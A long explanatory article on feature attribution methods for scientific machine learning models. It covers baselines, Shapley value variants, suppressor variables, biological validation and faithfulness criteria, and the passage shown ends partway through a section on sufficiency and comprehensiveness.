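# Evaluating feature attribution methods in science: robustness and interpretability for different user groups

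## What feature attributions are and how scientists use them

Feature attribution is a way of explaining a machine learning model's prediction for a particular input by scoring how much each input variable contributed to it. Scientists compute these scores for neural networks that grade eye disease from photographs of the retina, identify molecules that might kill bacteria, or estimate global warming from a temperature map. Such networks can be accurate but hard to interpret, because they compute predictions through many layers of arithmetic, and inspecting that arithmetic seldom reveals why a network rated one molecule as promising and not another.

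A model, for present purposes, is a function $f$. It takes a list of numbers $x = (x_1, \ldots, x_d)$, the input variables or features, and returns a number $f(x)$, the prediction. An input variable might be the temperature in one grid cell of a map, the activity of one gene, or the type of one atom. During training, a computer adjusts the numbers inside the function until its predictions fit known examples. An attribution is a second list of numbers, one score per input variable, and it belongs to a single prediction. (Researchers often average the sizes of the scores over many predictions to rank the variables overall. That throws away whether a variable pushed the prediction up or down.)

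A small made-up model shows why there is more than one way to fill in the list:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 3x_1 + 2x_1x_2$$

Suppose $x_1$ is the dose of a drug, $x_2$ is the dose of a booster, and $f$ is the predicted response. The booster does nothing alone, since $f$ is zero whenever $x_1$ is zero, but it strengthens the drug's effect. For a patient who takes one unit of each, the prediction is $3 + 2 = 5$. The drug alone accounts for three of those units. The other two appear only when the patient takes both, and the formula does not determine how to divide the credit for them between the drug and the booster.

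### Gradients

The simplest score is the gradient, which measures how fast the prediction changes when one input moves a little and the others stay put:

$$\text{gradient}_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) applied the gradient to image classifiers and called it saliency. They took its absolute value and read it as a map of the pixels that need to change least to move the score most. In the drug example, the two slopes are $3 + 2x_2$ and $2x_1$, so the gradient at (1,1) is (5,2). These numbers are rates of change, so their sum, 7, need not equal the prediction, 5.

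Input times gradient tries to turn the rate into a contribution by multiplying it by the size of the input:

$$a_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

At (1,1) both inputs equal one, so the scores are again (5,2). At (2,1) the methods differ, with the gradient giving (5,4) and input times gradient giving (10,4). Input times gradient is supposed to divide up the prediction, but its scores at (1,1) add up to 7 when the prediction is only 5, because it counts the joint effect in full for each input. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) point out in *Not Just A Black Box* that the product is a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero. The estimate is exact for a linear model but can be far off for a model with curves or interactions.

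It can also be zero for an input that matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a one-variable function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so both methods give the input a score of zero, although it is the only reason the output is 1. Shrikumar and colleagues found a similar failure in genomics. They trained a network to recognise 200-letter DNA sequences that contain two short patterns, GATA and CAGATG. Input times gradient missed GATA. Their own method, DeepLIFT, compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a reference input, and it gave both patterns high scores.

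### Baselines, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values

Comparing the input $x$ with a reference input $x'$, called the baseline, fixes the problem in each of these cases. The attribution then measures each variable's contribution relative to the baseline by dividing the difference $f(x) - f(x')$ among the variables.

Integrated Gradients, the method Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, walks in a straight line from the baseline to the input, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies by the distance each variable travelled:

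$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

With the baseline (0,0), a patient on neither drug nor booster, both doses equal $\alpha$ along the path. The slope for the drug is $3 + 2\alpha$, which averages to 4, and the slope for the booster is $2\alpha$, which averages to 1. The attribution is therefore (4,1), which sums to 5. Integrated Gradients scores always sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, a computer replaces the integral with a sum over steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough, and they recommend checking that the scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$.

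Shapley values come from the theory of cooperative games, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Let $N$ be the set of all $d$ variables and $v(S)$ the model's output when only the variables in the subset $S$ have their actual values. The score of variable $i$ is its average marginal contribution:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

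The weights are equivalent to adding the variables one at a time in every possible order and averaging each variable's contribution. With two variables there are two orders. Starting from (0,0), giving the drug first raises the response by 3, and the booster then adds 2. Giving the booster first changes nothing, and the drug then adds 5. The drug's average is $(3 + 5)/2 = 4$ and the booster's is $(2 + 0)/2 = 1$, so the answer is again (4,1).

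If we change the baseline to (0,1), a patient who already takes the booster, the attribution becomes (5,0), even though the model, the patient being explained and the prediction are the same. The booster's dose is constant along the path from the baseline, so Integrated Gradients gives it zero. The drug's slope is 5 along the whole path, so the drug gets 5. Shapley values give the same result because the drug adds 5 and the booster adds nothing in either order.

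| Method | Baseline | Scores for $x_1, x_2$ | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | none | 5, 2 | How fast does the response change with a slightly different dose? |
| Input times gradient | zero, built in | 5, 2 | How much would it fall if each dose went to zero, going by the current slope? |
| Integrated Gradients, Shapley values | (0,0) | 4, 1 | How do drug and booster share the response, compared with taking neither? |
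| Integrated Gradients, Shapley values | (0,1) | 5, 0 | What accounts for the response, compared with taking the booster alone? |

All of these rows are correct. A doctor deciding whether to add the drug for a patient already taking the booster needs the last row, and a doctor whose patient takes neither needs the row above it.

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can give different attributions. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input (1,3), with a baseline of zeros, Integrated Gradients assigns the whole output to $x_1$, the smaller and therefore limiting input, while Shapley values assign half to each variable. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between the two results "somewhat subjective". The case for each method rests partly on a proof that it alone meets certain reasonable requirements. However, *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients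 Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers have found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims for Integrated Gradients, and it provides four new sets of axioms that do single out the method within a class of methods. Such proofs can show which requirements a method meets, but not which requirements should matter to a scientist.

SHAP (short for SHapley Additive exPlanations) is the version of Shapley values that most scientists encounter. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) explain how to get from the average prediction, made without knowing any inputs, to the actual prediction. They define $v(S)$ as the model's expected output given the known values of the variables in $S$. They show that their scores are the only additive ones with three properties: the scores add up to the prediction, a missing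 variable gets zero, and a variable's score never falls when a change to the model increases its contribution or leaves it the same.

Exact computation is slow because 20 variables already have about a million subsets, so software approximates. Many versions fill in the absent variables with values from background data, as if the variables were independent. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics, this shortcut matches the conditional definition only when the variables are independent. The difference greatly affects whether a score describes the model or the real-world system being modeled.

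### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Unlike the methods so far, which need only the function $f$ or its slopes, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) needs the network's internals. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) treats the prediction as a quantity of "relevance" that is passed back from the output to the inputs, layer by layer, with the total staying the same at every layer. In the basic rule, each neuron divides its relevance among the neurons below in proportion to what they contributed to its sum. If a neuron holds 8 units of relevance and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, they receive 6 and 2. If they had contributed 3 and −1, they would receive 12 and −4, which still add up to 8.

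Bach and colleagues define LRP as a set of constraints that several rules satisfy, and these rules can give different scores. The scores also depend on the network's structure. Sundararajan and colleagues built two small networks that return the same output for every input and showed that LRP gives them different scores. For the same reason, the drug formula has no LRP scores until somebody builds a network that computes it. LRP also has a baseline, although the user doesn't choose it. Shrikumar and colleagues proved that for networks made of straight-line pieces, with bias terms included, the basic rule reduces to input times gradient, which compares the input to zero.

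Different attribution methods can give very different scores for the same forecasts. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, trained a network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that meteorologists use as a standard model of chaos, and computed seven kinds of score for its forecasts at 500 points. The scores fell into three clusters: the gradient alone, input times gradient with LRP, and Integrated Gradients with Shapley values. When the sign of the scores was taken into account, the correlation between the first two clusters was close to zero (−0.08 to 0.02). Within the second cluster, input times gradient correlated at 0.95 with two LRP rules but at only 0.68 with a third, which passes on only positive contributions. A scientist who switches methods because the software is easier to use may therefore be changing the question without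 noticing.

### One temperature map, four baselines

Climate science offers a clear real example of what a baseline does. In *Carefully choose the baseline*, Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) used 80 runs of a climate simulation covering 1850 to 2100. Each run combines the warming forced by greenhouse gases and other outside influences with its own random weather. They trained a network to estimate the average global temperature across all the runs from one year's temperature map of a single run, which has 10,512 grid cells. To do this well, the network has to separate the forced warming from natural swings such as El Niño. Its typical error on new runs was about 0.07 °C.

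For a simulated 2022 the network predicted 15.4 °C. Mamalakis and colleagues then explained this one prediction against four baselines.

| Baseline | Network's output for the baseline | Difference to explain | Where the scores concentrate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | almost 0 °C | about +15.4 °C | From 55°S to 55°N, and parts of Antarctica |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1 °C | +1.3 °C | The Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, the Southern Ocean and the northern Pacific |
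| The year 2025 | 15.7 °C | −0.3 °C | The northern Pacific and the Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18 °C | −2.6 °C | Much of the globe, above all the Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, the Southern Ocean and the northern Pacific |

The zero baseline is the common default, and here it gives the unsurprising result that the Earth is above freezing because the tropics and subtropics store heat. The Himalayas have low scores with this baseline but are among the most important regions when the baseline is the nineteenth century. In the third row, the simulated 2025 had a strong El Niño pattern in the tropical Pacific, yet the scores there were surprisingly low, which suggests that the network had learned to discount El Niño as natural variation.

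Integrated Gradients and a fast approximation of SHAP gave almost identical maps whenever they used the same baseline. The baseline mattered far more here than the choice between those two methods, although Mamalakis and colleagues attribute the agreement to a simple network and a nearly linear task. They add that geoscience papers typically did not discuss the baseline. Rescaling the data can also change the baseline unnoticed. Higgs and colleagues note that many researchers subtract the mean from each variable before training, so a baseline of zero represents average conditions. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and they offer a ten-item checklist to help researchers state theirs.

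### What scientists do with the scores

One use of feature attributions is to check a model. Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target. They noticed that several atoms in the same molecule had identical scores despite having different neighbours, which a chemist would expect to matter. The cause was a flaw in the architecture. The network did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms, so atoms of the same type with the same kinds of bonds all contributed equally. The attributions only had to be right about the model for this purpose, and the developers could confirm the flaw by reading the network's design.

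Scientists also use feature attributions to find hypotheses. Guzzi, Defilippo and colleagues (2026), in *A Computational Workflow Integrating Explainable AI and Database Mining*, describe how Wong and colleagues screened 39,312 compounds against the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus*, trained networks on the results, and used explanation algorithms to extract the molecular fragments behind the predictions. The fragments led the team to a new structural class of antibiotics, which it then tested in the laboratory and in mice. The explanations narrowed the search, but the evidence for the new class comes from those tests. Following a poor lead still wastes laboratory time. When Guzzi and colleagues trained their own antibacterial models several times, the lists of the 20 highest-scoring features had an average overlap of 0.54, where 1 means identical lists. Two lists with that overlap share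 about 14 features. A chemist who relied on a single run would have pursued several features that another run would have ranked lower.

The most demanding use of feature attributions is to support a claim about nature. In a 2024 study reviewed by Higgs and colleagues, Hunt and Turner trained a model to predict the behaviour of the low-pressure systems that bring much of the South Asian monsoon rain, and used SHAP to study how those systems intensify. They sensibly began by removing variables until every remaining pair had a correlation below 0.5, because a model can shift credit between variables that move together. Such a claim still requires that the attribution describe the model correctly and that the model describe the atmosphere correctly. Sarpong and Commey also stress that most attribution methods measure association, not the effect of an intervention.

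The people who read the scores differ as much as the uses. It helps to separate four user groups:

- Model developers know how the network works and look for bugs.
- Domain scientists, such as geneticists, chemists and climate researchers, know the subject and want to learn something about it. They may know little about the attribution method.
- Practitioners, such as doctors and weather forecasters, have to act on individual predictions.
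- Lay people, including patients and people who receive a storm warning, live with the result and may have no training in either field.

The same attribution score can serve several purposes. Sundararajan and colleagues computed attributions for a network that grades diabetic eye disease, and suggest that retina specialists could use them to judge borderline cases, decide how far to trust the network, and get ideas for further testing. An explanation that suits one of these uses may not suit another. Higgs and colleagues make the same point about forecasting, noting that a method can be mathematically valid but only partly relevant to a given group of users.

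### How often anyone checks

In at least one active field, the use of AI to subtype breast cancers, hardly any studies report testing their models' explanations. *Artificial Intelligence for Multi-omics Breast Cancer Subtype Prediction and Discovery* (Pilodiya, Noori Hoshyar et al., 2026) is a systematic review of 70 studies whose models combine two or more kinds of molecular measurement from a tumour, such as gene activity and chemical marks on the DNA. Of these studies, 59 trained a model to predict a known subtype or receptor status. Among those 59, 22 used an explicit attribution or feature-importance method, most often SHAP, and 25 reported a biological plausibility analysis, such as testing whether the selected genes cluster in known pathways. Two examined selected findings in an outside data resource, and one explicitly tested the stability, fidelity or robustness of its explanations.

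The reviewers counted only what the papers reported, so a few teams may have run tests they did not describe. Even so, the gap between 25 and 1 is large, and plausibility is an especially weak check in this field. Fifty-seven of the studies predicted the kind of subtypes that a standard test, PAM50, assigns from the activity of 50 genes. All 57 gave their models gene activity as an input, and none reported leaving out those 50 genes. A model can therefore do well partly by reconstructing the test that produced its labels. An attribution that then ranks well-known breast cancer genes highest will look plausible to an oncologist even if the model has learned nothing new about the disease.

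A score that looks right may not be right, so evaluating an attribution means asking three separate questions. The first is whether it is faithful, meaning that it describes what the model computes. Faithfulness needs its own tests, because plausibility, or how reasonable the attribution looks to a person, cannot establish it. The second is whether it is robust. The scores should change little when the input changes slightly and the prediction stays the same (input robustness), and models trained the same way from different random starting points should yield similar scores (retraining stability). The third is to whom it is interpretable, meaning which readers can draw correct conclusions from it. The drug example shows that a faithful and robust score can still mislead some readers. Against the baseline (0,1), the booster's score of zero is exactly right and would come out the same every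 time. A developer who knows the baseline will read it correctly, but a patient who does not may well stop taking the booster, which would lower the predicted response from 5 to 3.

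## Whether an attribution is true of the model or of nature

A faithful attribution supports the claim that the model uses a variable, but not the claim that the variable matters in the world. The first claim is enough for a developer looking for a bug, but a geneticist looking for the cause of a disease needs the second. Even a perfect model does not guarantee the second claim, because it can put a large weight on a variable that has no connection with what it predicts.

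### A useful variable with no connection to the target

Suppose one microphone picks up a speaker's voice and the hum of a machine, while another, right beside the machine, picks up only the hum. Write $z$ for the voice and $n$ for the hum, and let them be independent. The task is to recover the voice:

$$y = z, \qquad x_1 = z + n, \qquad x_2 = n$$

The model $f = x_1 - x_2$ recovers the voice exactly. Its weight on $x_2$ is −1, equal in size to its weight on $x_1$, although the hum by itself carries no information about the voice. Statisticians call a variable like $x_2$ a suppressor, because it improves the prediction by cancelling noise in another variable. If $z$ and $n$ are both normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, the best guess from $x_1$ alone is $x_1/2$, with a mean squared error of ½. Adding $x_2$ reduces the error to zero.

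When the voice is at 1 and the hum at 3, the inputs are (4,3) and the prediction is 1. Against a baseline of zeros, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both give (4,−3). These scores are faithful because the model subtracts the hum. But if $x_1$ were a blood marker that rises with both a disease and dehydration, and $x_2$ measured dehydration, a careless reader of the same scores would conclude that dehydration protects against the disease.

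Haufe and colleagues illustrated this problem for machine learning in 2014, and later work turned it into a general criticism of attribution methods. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) counts a feature as important only if it is statistically dependent on the target. It tested popular methods on synthetic linear data with known important features and found that many performed poorly when suppressors were present. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derived formulas for the scores that common methods produce in a two-variable linear case, to see which methods give importance to a pure suppressor.

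*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes how this affects people who use the scores. A suppressor often looks out of place to an expert, so an expert checking a model against prior knowledge may reject a good model. A counterfactual explanation, which describes a change to the inputs that would alter the prediction, may involve changing a suppressor, which would not affect the target in the real world. The scores also cannot reveal confounding, where some factor influences both an input and the target, because finding confounders requires first knowing which variables are associated with the target, and the scores do not show this.

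A fair reply to this criticism is that the hum, though uninformative on its own, is very informative to somebody who already knows $x_1$. If $x_1 = 4$, the best guess for the voice is 2, and learning that $x_2 = 3$ corrects it to 1. An engineer designing the recording system would want to know that. Dependence on the target is therefore one of several reasonable meanings of "important", and the suppressor results challenge a common way of reading the scores more than the scores themselves. The 2021 benchmark also covers only linear data, but *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) has since addressed the harder, non-linear case.

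### When a model can stand in for the world

*Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) sets out the conditions under which analysing a model teaches a scientist something about the world. Its running example is a researcher, Laura, who wants to know how students' language skills relate to their maths skills.

Laura first fits a straight line to data from Portuguese schools, where grades run from 0 to 20. Each extra point in Portuguese is associated with 0.77 more points in maths (95% confidence interval 0.63 to 0.91). She can read her answer directly from the model because that parameter represents something in the world. Then she trains a neural network on all the available student attributes. Its mean squared error is 8.9, against 16.0 for the line, but it is unclear what any of its weights corresponds to in a school. The argument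 therefore starts from the premise that scientists generally cannot learn about the world by inspecting the parts of such a network, which represents the phenomenon only as a whole, if at all.

The next premise is that training pushes a whole network towards the optimal predictor, the function with the smallest possible expected error. For squared error, this is the average outcome among cases with the same inputs, $m(x) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X = x]$. For absolute error, it is the median outcome. The distribution of the target given the inputs, $P(Y \mid X)$, determines the optimal predictor for each standard measure of error. If the optimal predictor could not help a scientist answer a question, no network that approximates it will.

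Laura's question passes this test. She wants the expected maths grade given only the Portuguese grade, $X_p$, while the network also uses the other attributes, $X_{-p}$. She gets from one to the other by averaging:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_p] = \mathbb{E}_{X_{-p} \mid X_p}\big[m(X) \mid X_p\big]$$

The subscript matters because Laura has to average over the attributes that students with a given Portuguese grade actually have, not over every combination she could enter into the network. An auditor looking for faults may well want to test the network on impossible students, but the grades it predicts for them can't teach Laura anything about real students.

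Two sources of error remain. Laura uses a trained network instead of the optimal predictor, and data from a limited number of students instead of the whole population. Freiesleben and colleagues call the resulting errors model error and estimation error. They require the calculation to be continuous, so that a nearly optimal network gives a nearly correct answer. They gauge both errors by how much the answer varies across different trained models and different selections of data. Laura's 95% band is narrow for Portuguese grades between 8 and 17 and wide outside that range. Most of the uncertainty comes from the model, so she would be badly overconfident if she reported only the estimation error.

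The full band also depends on the assumption that the learning algorithm is unbiased, meaning that over many training sets its models would average out to the optimal predictor. Freiesleben and colleagues admit that nobody can test this assumption, and it is the weakest part of the account. If a type of network misses the same pattern every time, the band will be narrow and in the wrong place.

The account clears up most of the puzzle about the microphones. The model there is already optimal, so we only need to choose which question to ask. The best estimate of the voice from the hum alone is zero, however loud the hum. Predicting the voice without the hum would raise the mean squared error by ½. Both results are true of the world, and the attribution of −3 matches neither value.

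Even when every step works, Laura learns only about association. To tell whether extra lessons in Portuguese would raise a student's maths grade, she would need an experiment or strong assumptions about what causes what.

### Two kinds of Shapley value

Users of Shapley values are also divided between auditing a model and learning about the world. To compute $v(S)$, they have to fill in the variables outside $S$, usually in one of two ways. The interventional version draws them from background data regardless of the known values, while the conditional version draws them from cases that match those values.

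Interventional and conditional Shapley values differ for the model $f = x_1$ when $x_2$ is an exact copy of $x_1$. If both features have mean zero, the average prediction is 0, and the prediction at (1,1) is 1. Knowing only $x_1$ gives an output of 1 in both versions, so the difference comes from the case where only $x_2$ is known. The interventional version sets $x_2$ to 1 but still draws $x_1$ from the background, where it averages zero, so $v(\{2\}) = 0$. The conditional version considers only cases in which $x_2$ is 1, where $x_1$ is also 1, so $v(\{2\}) = 1$. Averaging each feature's contribution over the two orders in which the features can be added gives attributions of (1,0) for the interventional version and (½,½) for the conditional one.

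The same arithmetic applies to the microphones. In the conditional version, knowing only $x_1 = 4$ gives an expected prediction of 2, knowing only $x_2 = 3$ gives 0, and knowing both gives 1. The hum therefore contributes 0 if it is added first and −1 if it is added second, for an average of −½.

| Model and input | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| $f = x_1$ with $x_2$ an exact copy, at (1,1) | 1, 0 | ½, ½ |
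| $f = x_1 - x_2$ with $x_2$ a suppressor, at (4,3) | 4, −3 | 1½, −½ |

The conditional version shrinks the suppressor's score in this case but does not remove it.

Sarpong and Commey contrast interventional scores, which describe how forcing a variable to its baseline value would change the prediction, with conditional scores, which describe how observing the variable changes the expected prediction. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the interventional version for almost every use because they think the conditional one confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional version for risk management because the interventional one tests the model on combinations of inputs that never occur.

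Part of the dispute is whether a variable that the model ignores should ever get credit. Kumar and colleagues recount in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) that Merrick and Taly find such credit paradoxical, while Adler and colleagues consider it a good thing because it reveals indirect influence. Kumar and colleagues see serious problems with both versions of Shapley values. The conditional version, which can credit an ignored variable, needs an extra model of how the variables relate to each other, and the interventional version, which gives it no credit, needs predictions for inputs unlike any in the training data.

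Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that neither version is right in general and that the choice should depend on the purpose. For a scientist, the conditional version is usually the better choice. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) describes a test on gene expression (how active each gene is) in a blood cancer, in which conditional scores identified more of the true underlying variables. Freiesleben and colleagues also choose conditional Shapley values for questions about the world.

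Sarpong and Commey, however, list "mechanism discovery" among the natural uses of the interventional version, assuming that the features can be changed independently. This is sound advice if the mechanism is the model's own, but interventional scores can mislead about mechanisms in nature. When $x_2$ is a copy of $x_1$, the models $f = x_1$ and $f = x_2$ make the same prediction in every case that ever occurs, yet their interventional scores are (1,0) and (0,1). The difference comes from an accident of training, not from anything in the world. The conditional scores are (½,½) for both models, but they do not identify a cause either. If $x_1$ causes a disease and $x_2$ merely accompanies it, $x_2$ still gets half the credit.

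### Why genes make the gap wide

Exact copies are rare, but the two versions can differ greatly without them. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) has a similar example with two yes-or-no variables, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, that agree with probability $p$. The model again uses only $x_1$. At (1,1) the prediction is ½ above average. The unused variable's interventional score is zero for every $p$, while its conditional score is $(p - ½)/2$. The conditional score is therefore zero if the variables are unrelated ($p = 0.5$), but 0.2, or 40% of the total, if they agree 90% of the time.

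Genetic data contain many such variables. People inherit DNA in long stretches, so neighbouring variants tend to occur together (linkage disequilibrium). Farooq, Atito and colleagues (2026), in *Transformer models in genomics*, warn that gradient-based attributions are sensitive to this correlation. Measurements of gene activity in single cells raise the same problem, because many genes rise and fall together. Li, Aziz and colleagues (2026), in *Toward trustworthy virtual cells*, point out that a model can correctly predict how a cell responds to a treatment and still give high scores to genes that merely vary along with the genes driving the response.

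Correlation on this scale also makes both versions harder to compute well. Interventional scores require predictions for combinations of variants that hardly anyone carries. To compute conditional scores, researchers have to model how thousands of genes vary together, which Freiesleben and colleagues note can be harder than the original prediction problem.

An unrealistic input can still be useful. A researcher using *in silico* mutagenesis changes one DNA letter at a time on a computer and records how the model's prediction changes. The altered sequence may not exist in any living person, but a laboratory could make it. Farooq and colleagues consider this the kind of attribution closest to what an experimenter means by the effect of a variant. It is a sensible way to plan an experiment, as long as nobody mistakes the model's prediction for an unfamiliar sequence for an experimental result.

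### ProteinTalks and the gene AKR1C3

In a case from cancer research, an attribution suggested a hypothesis that researchers then tested by experiment. Sun, Qian and colleagues, in *A perturbation proteomics-based foundation model for virtual cell construction*, collected over 38 million measurements of how proteins in breast cancer cells respond to perturbation. They used them to train ProteinTalks, a model that predicts, among other things, how well drugs work. According to Li and colleagues, SHAP scores for this model pointed to the gene AKR1C3 as a source of drug resistance. The researchers then used small interfering RNA to reduce the cells' production of the protein that the gene encodes, and the result supported the gene's proposed role.

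The attribution was useful for choosing AKR1C3 as a candidate to test, but it could not rule out that AKR1C3 only rises and falls with the real cause of resistance. The knockdown tested this directly by lowering AKR1C3 itself. Li and colleagues describe the case as an exception that depended on unusually rich data and on the laboratory test, and they stress that it does not make SHAP values evidence of a mechanism.

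AKR1C3 was already suspected of making cancer cells resistant to drugs. *The role of AKR1 family in tamoxifen resistant invasive lobular breast cancer*, from 2021, reports that breast cancer cells sensitive to tamoxifen needed a higher dose of the drug when researchers raised their AKR1C3 levels, and that resistant cells needed a lower dose when researchers knocked the gene out. *Aldo-Keto Reductase 1C3 Mediates Chemotherapy Resistance in Esophageal Adenocarcinoma via ROS Detoxification*, also from 2021, reports that cisplatin killed oesophageal cancer cells more readily after a knockdown of the gene. There is also a plausible mechanism, since *AKR1C3 in carcinomas* describes how the enzyme the gene encodes inactivates drugs such as doxorubicin.

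ProteinTalks therefore recovered a gene that other laboratories had already tied to resistance. That is reassuring about the model, but it makes the successful knockdown a weaker test of whether SHAP can find new targets. One success is also not enough to estimate a hit rate. Researchers would have to knock down a batch of high-scoring proteins and a batch of low-scoring ones, and compare the results.

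### Enrichment, replication and intervention

Most teams that publish a list of high-scoring genes support it with evidence weaker than a knockdown experiment. A useful test of each kind of evidence is whether it would rule out a passenger gene, which does not drive the disease itself but varies along with the gene that does.

Enrichment analysis tests whether the high-scoring genes cluster in known biological pathways. *DeepDTF* (2026), a typical example, presents a model of how cancers respond to drugs. It ranks genes by signed SHAP score, then looks for pathways whose genes gather near the top of the list, which it links to sensitivity, or near the bottom, which it links to resistance. Looking for pathways is reasonable because lists of single genes are unstable and hard to interpret. But a passenger gene will often pass this test, since genes that vary together often belong to the same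 pathway. Enrichment also favors results that agree with what biologists already believe, so it mostly tests plausibility. Li and colleagues similarly complain that pathway labels researchers attach after the fact can sound convincing without any causal evidence.

External replication tests whether a finding holds in data that played no part in producing it. Farooq and colleagues describe InsightGWAS, a model that re-ranks genetic variants from existing association studies. It prioritises variants directly and is not an attribution method, but its findings need the same kind of support. Applied to migraine data from 53,109 patients and 230,876 controls, it produced 293 previously unreported candidate locations in the genome. Enrichment analysis linked the results to pathways as broad as "cation binding", which does little to narrow down the biology of migraine. Two of the locations, in the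 genes SCN11A and HORMAD2, also held up in independent sequencing data. This is much better evidence for those two, because a quirk of one dataset is unlikely to recur in another. However, passengers and suppressors can also replicate. If two variants are inherited together in both populations, the harmless one will replicate about as well as the harmful one.

Intervention can identify the passenger, because changing it alone does not affect the disease process. In genetics the usual tools are CRISPR, which edits or silences a chosen stretch of DNA, and reporter assays, which measure whether a piece of DNA switches a gene on. Farooq and colleagues require such experiments, or agreement with known effects of variants on gene activity, before anyone makes a biological or clinical claim. They call an attribution "a hypothesis about biology, not evidence of it". This is right about causes but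 slightly too strong for associations, since an analysis of a model can be evidence of an association under the conditions that Freiesleben and colleagues set out.

A knockdown in a cell line shows only what happens in that cell line. Li and colleagues call for stronger tests of more ambitious claims, moving from cells to organoids (small laboratory-grown tissues) and beyond. They also recommend measuring the outcome with a different kind of data than the model was trained on. If a model was trained on gene activity, for example, a change in the cells' shape or survival is a more independent check than another measurement of gene activity.

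The best evidence also depends on what the scientist wants to claim. A blood marker can be useful for diagnosis without causing the disease, and for that purpose replication in new patients matters more than a knockdown experiment. Scientists in some fields cannot intervene at all. Nobody can rerun a monsoon season with drier air, so the SHAP study of monsoon storms has to rely on independent data and explicit causal assumptions. According to Freiesleben and colleagues, a partial dependence plot, which shows the average prediction as one variable changes, gives the causal effect of that variable if the measured variables are enough to rule out confounding and the model predicts the average outcome optimally. Judging whether the measured variables are enough requires knowledge of the atmosphere that the model cannot provide.

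## Faithfulness to the model and how it is tested

Faithfulness is difficult to check because nobody knows the correct scores for a large trained network. Researchers usually test it by changing the input and checking whether the prediction changes as the scores imply. This test has many versions, and two of them can lead to opposite conclusions about the same explanation.

### Infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness

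Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, use three established criteria to illustrate the problem. Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2019, treats an attribution as a forecast. Write $a$ for the list of scores and $I$ for the amounts that a tester subtracts from the inputs. The scores forecast that the prediction will fall by $\sum_i a_i I_i$. Infidelity is the average squared error of this forecast over a distribution $\mu$ of changes, so lower is better:

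$$\text{INFD}(a) = \mathbb{E}_{I \sim \mu}\Big[\Big(\sum_i a_i I_i - \big[f(x) - f(x - I)\big]\Big)^2\Big]$$

The tester's choice of $\mu$ matters. In the earlier drug and booster example, with $f = 3x_1 + 2x_1x_2$ and one unit of each, input times gradient gave the scores (5,2) and Integrated Gradients gave (4,1).

| Change | Actual fall in response | Forecast from (5,2) | Forecast from (4,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
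| Remove the drug | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Remove the booster | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Remove both | 5 | 7 | 5 |

If the tester removes one medicine at a time, (5,2) has an infidelity of 0 and (4,1) has an infidelity of 1. If the tester always removes both, their infidelities are 4 and 0. The ranking of the two methods reverses, although the model, the patient and the criterion are the same.

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness, which DeYoung and colleagues introduced in 2020 for text classifiers, evaluate a set of selected features $R$ instead of a list of scores. To apply them to an attribution, testers usually let $R$ be the few features with the highest scores. Let $x^{R}$ be the input with only the features in $R$ kept, $x^{\setminus R}$ the input with those features deleted, and $f$ the probability of the predicted class:

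$$\text{SUFF}(R) = f(x) - f(x^{R}), \qquad \text{COMP}(R) = f(x) - f(x^{\setminus R})$$

A good explanation has a low sufficiency score, because the selected features alone are enough to maintain the prediction, and a high comprehensiveness score, because removing those features lowers the prediction.

Suppose a model $f$ has three features, each present (1) or absent (0), and $f(1,1,1) = 1$. One explanation selects feature 1 and another selects feature 2.

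| Selected feature | Prediction with it alone | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Prediction without it | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $f(1,0,0) = 0.9$ | 0.1 | $f(0,1,1) = 0.8$ | 0.2 |
| 2 | $f(0,1,0) = 0.1$ | 0.9 | $f(1,0,1) = 0.2$ | 0.8 |

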